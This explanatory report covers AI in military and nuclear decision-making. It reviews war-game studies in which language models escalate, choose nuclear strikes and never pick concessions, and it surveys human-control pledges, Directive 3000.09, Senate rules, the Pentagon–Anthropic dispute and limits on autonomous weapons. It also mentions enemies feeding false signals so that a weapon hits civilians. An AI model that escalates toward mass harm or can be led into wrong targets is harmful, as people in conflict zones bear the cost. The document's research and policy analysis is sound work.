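Software can play far more war games than people can. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three opening scenarios. In each, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack.

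All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. Because the eight countries took so many actions, that averaged more than one nuclear action per simulation. The rate was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

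The researchers' escalation score gives a peaceful act −2 points, military posturing 4 and a nuclear attack 60. A country that engages in military posturing once and makes one peace offer therefore has a positive score, so the scores show the mixture of actions less clearly than the counts of each kind of action do.

Simple changes can make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and an instruction that makes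 a model cautious might also make it give way to an aggressor.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns, with both sides choosing their moves simultaneously. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Three games involved all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minor one to surrender, and no model chose any of them.

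Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a rule for simulating accidents replaced it with the most extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. Threats seldom led to de-escalation either. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

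GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn after which the side that was behind would lose. It did not reduce the time GPT-5.2 had to think, so the result does not show that haste makes a model dangerous. The result fits Horowitz's worry about leaders who expect to lose soon, though the deadline games also used different scenarios, which could explain part of the difference.

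A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. On questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them less than 2 per cent of the time.

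Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models had an opponent, a history of broken promises and a contest to win.

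The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers on escalation agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, although some of that difference may reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

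### How human players compare

None of these studies had people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three older OpenAI models. Both the experts and the models advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through, an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors, and the players had to decide what to do next.

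Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than people to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models could not imitate differences between people. It made no significant difference whether Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the players' discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

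That harmony matters to anyone who hopes to replace a group of advisers with a model, because disagreement can bring out other options, as it did for Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis.

### What the simulations leave out

The studies of language models tested which actions the models choose, but none tested what happens when a crisis moves faster. A turn in a simulation can represent a day even if the software completes it in seconds. Researchers could test the effect of speed by giving human teams the same crisis and the same AI advice, allowing some teams one minute for each decision and others an hour, and counting how often each group recognises an accident.

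Simulated leaders also face no deaths among their own people and no elections. The games leave out much of what slows real governments, such as allies who object, officers who question an order and private messages to the other side. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in questions about arms control. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. A fixed list of choices can therefore make a model look more extreme than it would be in conversation.

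The studies also do not establish why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models learned from writing about international relations, which pays more attention to how conflicts grow than to how they end. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people. League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed AI players, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is unknown. Until developers know the cause, they cannot be confident that a fix that works in one game will work in another.

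The results justify repeatedly testing any model that will advise a headquarters, in the form its staff will use. However, they cannot provide an estimate of the 5 per cent figure in the delegation game.

### Petrov's false alarm

Nuclear forces have faced short deadlines for decades. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Officers need some of that time to check the warning and brief their leaders, who may have only a few minutes left to decide.

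On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. US-Soviet relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

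Petrov used knowledge that the satellite system did not have. Engineers could now write his reasoning into software, for example by having it flag any small attack as a possible false alarm until radar confirms it. But an enemy who learned of such a rule could start a war with a few missiles aimed at command centres. Petrov also may not have prevented a war, since he had no power to order a launch and the officers above him could have doubted the alarm too.

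The Soviet Union later built a system known as the "dead hand" to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues see it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. By most accounts, duty officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. The system could have reduced the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, because leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait.

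### Who has promised human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

| State | Statement |
|---|---|
| **United States** | 2026: a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions |
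| **Russia** | 2026: human judgement has a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons |
| **China** | 2024, jointly with the United States: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| **United Kingdom** | 2022: human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| **France** | 2022, jointly with the United States and Britain: human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
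| **India** | 2026: decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| **Pakistan** | In a statement to the UN: supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. India's statement covers only decisions, whereas the American and French statements also cover the information behind them, and so might restrict software that drafts a president's options. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that governments lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

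A person with the final say can still make a decision based on false information. Automation bias may lead a president to trust a mistaken warning, and a leader with four minutes has little chance to question it. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* therefore calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Fighting with conventional weapons could also lead to nuclear war despite the promises. If an automated exchange of fire at sea led to an attack on a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles, a human leader would still make the nuclear decision, but in much worse circumstances.

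### Could faster analysis give leaders more time?

The time software can save could matter even more to leaders facing a nuclear warning than to an officer preparing a strike. Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes. Checking the warning takes 12 minutes and carrying out an order takes five, so leaders have 13 minutes to decide. If software cuts the checking to two minutes, they have 23, and could use the extra ten to wait for radar confirmation or telephone the other government. SIPRI accepts that AI can improve warning but also sees new risks of accidental escalation. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might reduce misperception and help monitor arms-control agreements.

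The benefit depends on who gets the extra minutes. Commanders could use them to prepare a faster launch, and an opponent who noticed might shorten its own procedures. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that tools that replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition will be destabilising. By his argument, a leader who spent all 23 minutes reading a machine's recommendation might be worse off than one who spent 13 minutes questioning advisers. Software that checks a warning and shows its evidence is easier to justify than software that also proposes the response.

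Automatic defence can also give a government more time to decide how to respond. A government whose fleet has stopped nine out of ten missiles has less reason to retaliate within the hour than one whose fleet is sinking. People can then decide whether to counterattack, even though machines fired the interceptors. But an opponent may find a very good missile defence threatening, because a country would have less to fear from striking first if it could intercept the missiles its opponent had left.

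## Who should limit delegation, and how?

Even when a fleet's interceptors launch without anyone's approval, they operate within limits that people set beforehand. For example, the system is allowed to fire at missiles but not at ships, only within a certain range, and only while the captain leaves the automatic mode on. Where approving each shot would take too long, these limits are most of the human control that remains. They do little if the people they restrain can drop them at will, so it matters who sets them.

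### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Under the directive, the people who command or operate a weapon with autonomous functions must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. According to the Congressional Research Service, that judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than each shot, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official in 2023 as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

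The directive relies on testing and review instead. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against missiles are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy defense secretary can waive them for an urgent military need.

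Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. Vagueness is reasonable in a rule that has to cover both a ship's gun and a robot in a city, but it also makes it hard to show that a commander exercised too little judgement.

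The directive's categories also have gaps. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one, or who would answer for a mistake if it did. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to settle such cases and to say which category AI agents that plan operations belong in.

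A weapon can also change category with no change to its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a unit dropped that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon, and a review of its hardware alone would miss the change.

### A revision due in September

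President Trump's June order on AI, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a "relatively obscure" document that was suddenly at the centre of an argument in Washington. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it.

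Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order, requesting answers to six questions by 26 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in host countries, whether the Pentagon had enough staff to work on civilian harm, and whether it told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory or passing through it.

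His other two questions concern a less familiar danger, that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American weapon. The United States fights from bases in other countries, whose governments could close them after a bad accident. To get a base closed, an enemy might, for example, feed false signals to a weapon until it hit a nearby village. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this possibility and how it would balance the risk against rapid adoption. A weapon that works well in ordinary trials could still fail in this way, because nobody in those trials is trying to make it kill the wrong people.

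### The Senate committee's rules

A directive is easy to change, which helps when technology moves quickly, but it leaves the department to set its own limits. A law lasts longer and comes from outside the department. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft of the annual defence bill that included rules on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

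The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added checkable conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and record how it chose its targets. The draft would write the existing reviews into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee wanted to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent their use.

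The near-miss database may be the most useful of these measures. Armies fire real interceptors so rarely that each unit learns little from its own accidents. If every service reported each time software picked the wrong target and someone stopped it, testers would learn which mistakes are common before those mistakes killed anyone. The committee assigned performance checks to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

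Other proposals went further. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons, because some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" (Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Read strictly, the final-say rule would ban firing a ship's gun in automatic mode, but if switching the gun on counted as the final say, the rule would change little.

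Most of this debate concerns weapons, but Just Security noted in August that other military uses of AI can also harm civilians. A rule for weapons that choose their own targets would not cover Maven, because a person still gives the order. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst said lawmakers also wanted "some kind of governance" around software for planning strikes. That would cover the kind of system under which the school in Minab stayed on a target list.

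The rules had a difficult route through Congress. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up its bill, but it needed 60 votes to proceed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version eight days later, so negotiators had to reconcile a House bill with a text that only a Senate committee had approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft ordered updates to policy on autonomous weapons but did not strengthen human oversight.

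The negotiators released their bill on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Only the June provisions they kept can become law, and only if Congress and the president approve the bill. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has sections on particular equipment, such as autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Such rules can be much more exact than a single rule covering all weapons, but Congress would need a new one for each kind of system.

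Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found in a poll that 75 per cent of Americans want meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force. The alternative in the question was to leave those decisions "entirely to AI systems", which few officials propose. The result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept a slower missile defence.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

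Companies that supply AI models can also set limits through their contracts. Hegseth's January demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with Anthropic's terms, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to remove those limits. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers that a foreign enemy might control. The Arms Control Association calls these actions "unprecedented" against a prominent American technology company.

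Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with scattered personal data. It said it supported other military work and knew of no mission its two limits had obstructed. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance or weapons without human involvement. It held that elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission during an operation.

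Anthropic sued in two courts in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the company could probably show that the government had punished it for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a different law, giving more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to the company's financial losses. Both rulings were interim and did not settle the cases.

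No American law bans fully autonomous weapons in general, and neither does the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore leaves the limit to a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that it makes policy for every other weapon too. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in the same week and published a clause barring the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or policy requires human control. The clause's scope depends on how much control those rules require.

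A supplier knows things that a legislature doesn't, such as how often its model misreads an image or invents a fact, and it can refuse to sell the model for tasks the model fails at. But it often can't see what happens on a classified network, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's role in Iran showed. A supplier's limits also apply only to its own product, and a customer who dislikes them can buy another, as the Pentagon did. Whichever side one takes in the dispute, contract terms work best as a statement of what the supplier has tested and are weak as a general rule for war.

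### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain's policy is close to the American one. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set before the mission. A House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which made the promise hard to test.

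NATO has principles for using AI but no rule for weapons. Under its 2021 AI strategy, members are meant to use AI lawfully, keep people accountable, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member decides what this means for its own forces. The principles may still help allies who fight together. Before an American drone flies over British troops, for example, a British officer could ask how to switch it off.

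Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The UN's 2023 New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that governments had made modest progress without meeting its core goals, partly because they disagree about definitions. The talks also work by consensus, so one country can block a text. Russia and the United States have resisted a new treaty. China has said it could support a ban on weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn to exceed their instructions, but such a ban would cover almost none of the weapons armies want to buy.

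A treaty is the only one of these limits that could also bind an opponent, so it would answer the objection that one side's restraint rewards the other. It would be hard to enforce. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer denied it. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has used the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without contact with its operator. In neither case could an outsider tell from the wreckage whether a person had approved the attack.

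The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed a more practical approach in 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those designed to attack people, and to restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks. A commander could apply most of those restrictions even without a treaty.

### A five-second delay

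In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft, but not defences against incoming shells, rockets and missiles. Commanders could waive the delay when an operation required it, or lengthen it when many civilians were nearby.

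The five-second figure comes from two kinds of research. In studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car, people with less than about three seconds could not build even a minimal picture of the road. Drivers' understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, then levelled off. In research on telling friend from enemy in combat, information about positions became much less useful once it was about ten seconds late. Viteznik chose five seconds as a point between the lower and upper bounds.

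The driving studies support a minimum of three seconds better than they support five. By their own measure, seven would be better, and they test whether a person has noticed the cars around them, which is a different task from judging whether a building is a lawful target. The combat research shows the harm from delayed data but does not establish a maximum thinking time. An officer who receives a position ten seconds late has old information, but one who thinks for ten seconds while watching a live picture still has current information.

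Five seconds could still do some good for a simple visual check. The West Point cadets usually resisted the AI's bad advice within ten seconds, though the picture contained everything they needed. But five seconds is far too little to check a target that software has inferred from phone records. Reviewers reportedly spent four times as long on each of Lavender's targets.

The officer also has less time for each recommendation when several arrive together. If ten appear at once and all ten five-second clocks start together, the officer has half a second for each. To give the officer five full seconds per target, the rule would have to run the delays one after another, which would take 50 seconds for ten. Viteznik also does not specify what happens if the officer does nothing. A system that holds fire until someone presses a button is much safer than one that attacks when the clock runs out.

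Her main example, the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, shows a problem with the exemption for missiles. The battery's crew had less than ten seconds to react, and the software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Under her rule, that classification would have removed the delay when a second look could have saved the Tornado's crew. The exemption fails whenever the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile. Tying the exemption to the situation instead would be safer. A headquarters could suspend the delay during a missile attack and restore it when most of the aircraft in the sky are friendly.

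The proposed five-second delay would make little difference in most operations. It would lengthen a 20-minute targeting cycle by less than half of one per cent, and a target such as a building would still be there. The delay would matter in a close fight between vehicles, where the slower side may be killed before it ends. Commanders would probably waive the rule in such fights, although that is also where soldiers and civilians are easiest to confuse. The rule's best feature is that it sets a number, which an investigator could check in a log, unlike "appropriate" judgement. Frequent waivers would be visible too.

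### Limits by area, duration and target

Limits on area, duration and target suit weapons that fly beyond radio contact because, unlike a five-second delay, they do not require a person near each attack. Just Security's example of scattered tanks shows how the limits work together. A tank that can drive 30 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within ten kilometres of its starting point after 20 minutes, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes the area is only about 20 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time.

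Suppose there are 20 civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a tank. A swarm that examined every vehicle in the larger circle would examine about 6,300 and attack about six by mistake. In the smaller circle it would examine about 390 and attack 0.4 by mistake on average. Over an ocean with one civilian ship per 100 square kilometres, a swarm with the same software would examine about three ships in the larger circle and attack one by mistake about once every 300 missions. A limit on area is therefore of little use unless the commander also knows who is inside it.

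That supports the position Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, takes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He would accept autonomous weapons in what he calls low-clutter places, listing high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, he approved fire on what his snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy. The fire wounded two American Rangers. The case shows that careful people with good information also make terrible mistakes, and Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He would still keep a person in charge because, he argues, judging intent in a ruined street takes an understanding of people that software lacks. Better software could weaken that argument, but his mistake doesn't show whether a person or software would be wrong more often.

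Each limit fails in its own way:

| Limit | What it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Area** | Attacks on anyone outside a boundary | Jamming misleads the weapon about where it is, or civilians are inside |
| **Duration** | Changes since the commander last checked | The commander's picture was wrong from the start |
| **Target type** | Attacks on anything that does not match | The software misidentifies an object, or the enemy disguises one |
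| **Delay before firing** | Mistakes that a person can see quickly | The evidence takes longer to read than the delay allows |

Limits on area and duration have an advantage over limits on target type, because they still hold when the recognition software is wrong. A weapon needs only a clock and a reliable position to stay within them. Limits on target type depend on the recognition software, which is the part of the weapon most likely to make a mistake, although some types are much easier to recognise than others. A military radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects produce, while a fighter without a uniform looks like a civilian.

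A weapon also needs an instruction for what to do when it reaches a limit, such as return, land or destroy itself. Testers can check this instruction before a war by jamming the weapon's radio and navigation at the edge of its permitted area and seeing what it does.

No single body can set every limit. Congress can't know whether a road is full of refugees that day, and a commander under pressure shouldn't be able to decide that a weapon needs no off switch. A law could require every autonomous mission to have a boundary, an end time and a list of permitted targets, and require the weapon to record them. The directive could set the tests, maximum area and maximum duration for each kind of weapon, based partly on what the supplier has shown its software can do. The commander would choose a smaller area and shorter duration for the day and sign those limits. After an accident, investigators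 could compare the signed limits with the weapon's log to see whether the weapon exceeded them or a person set them too wide.
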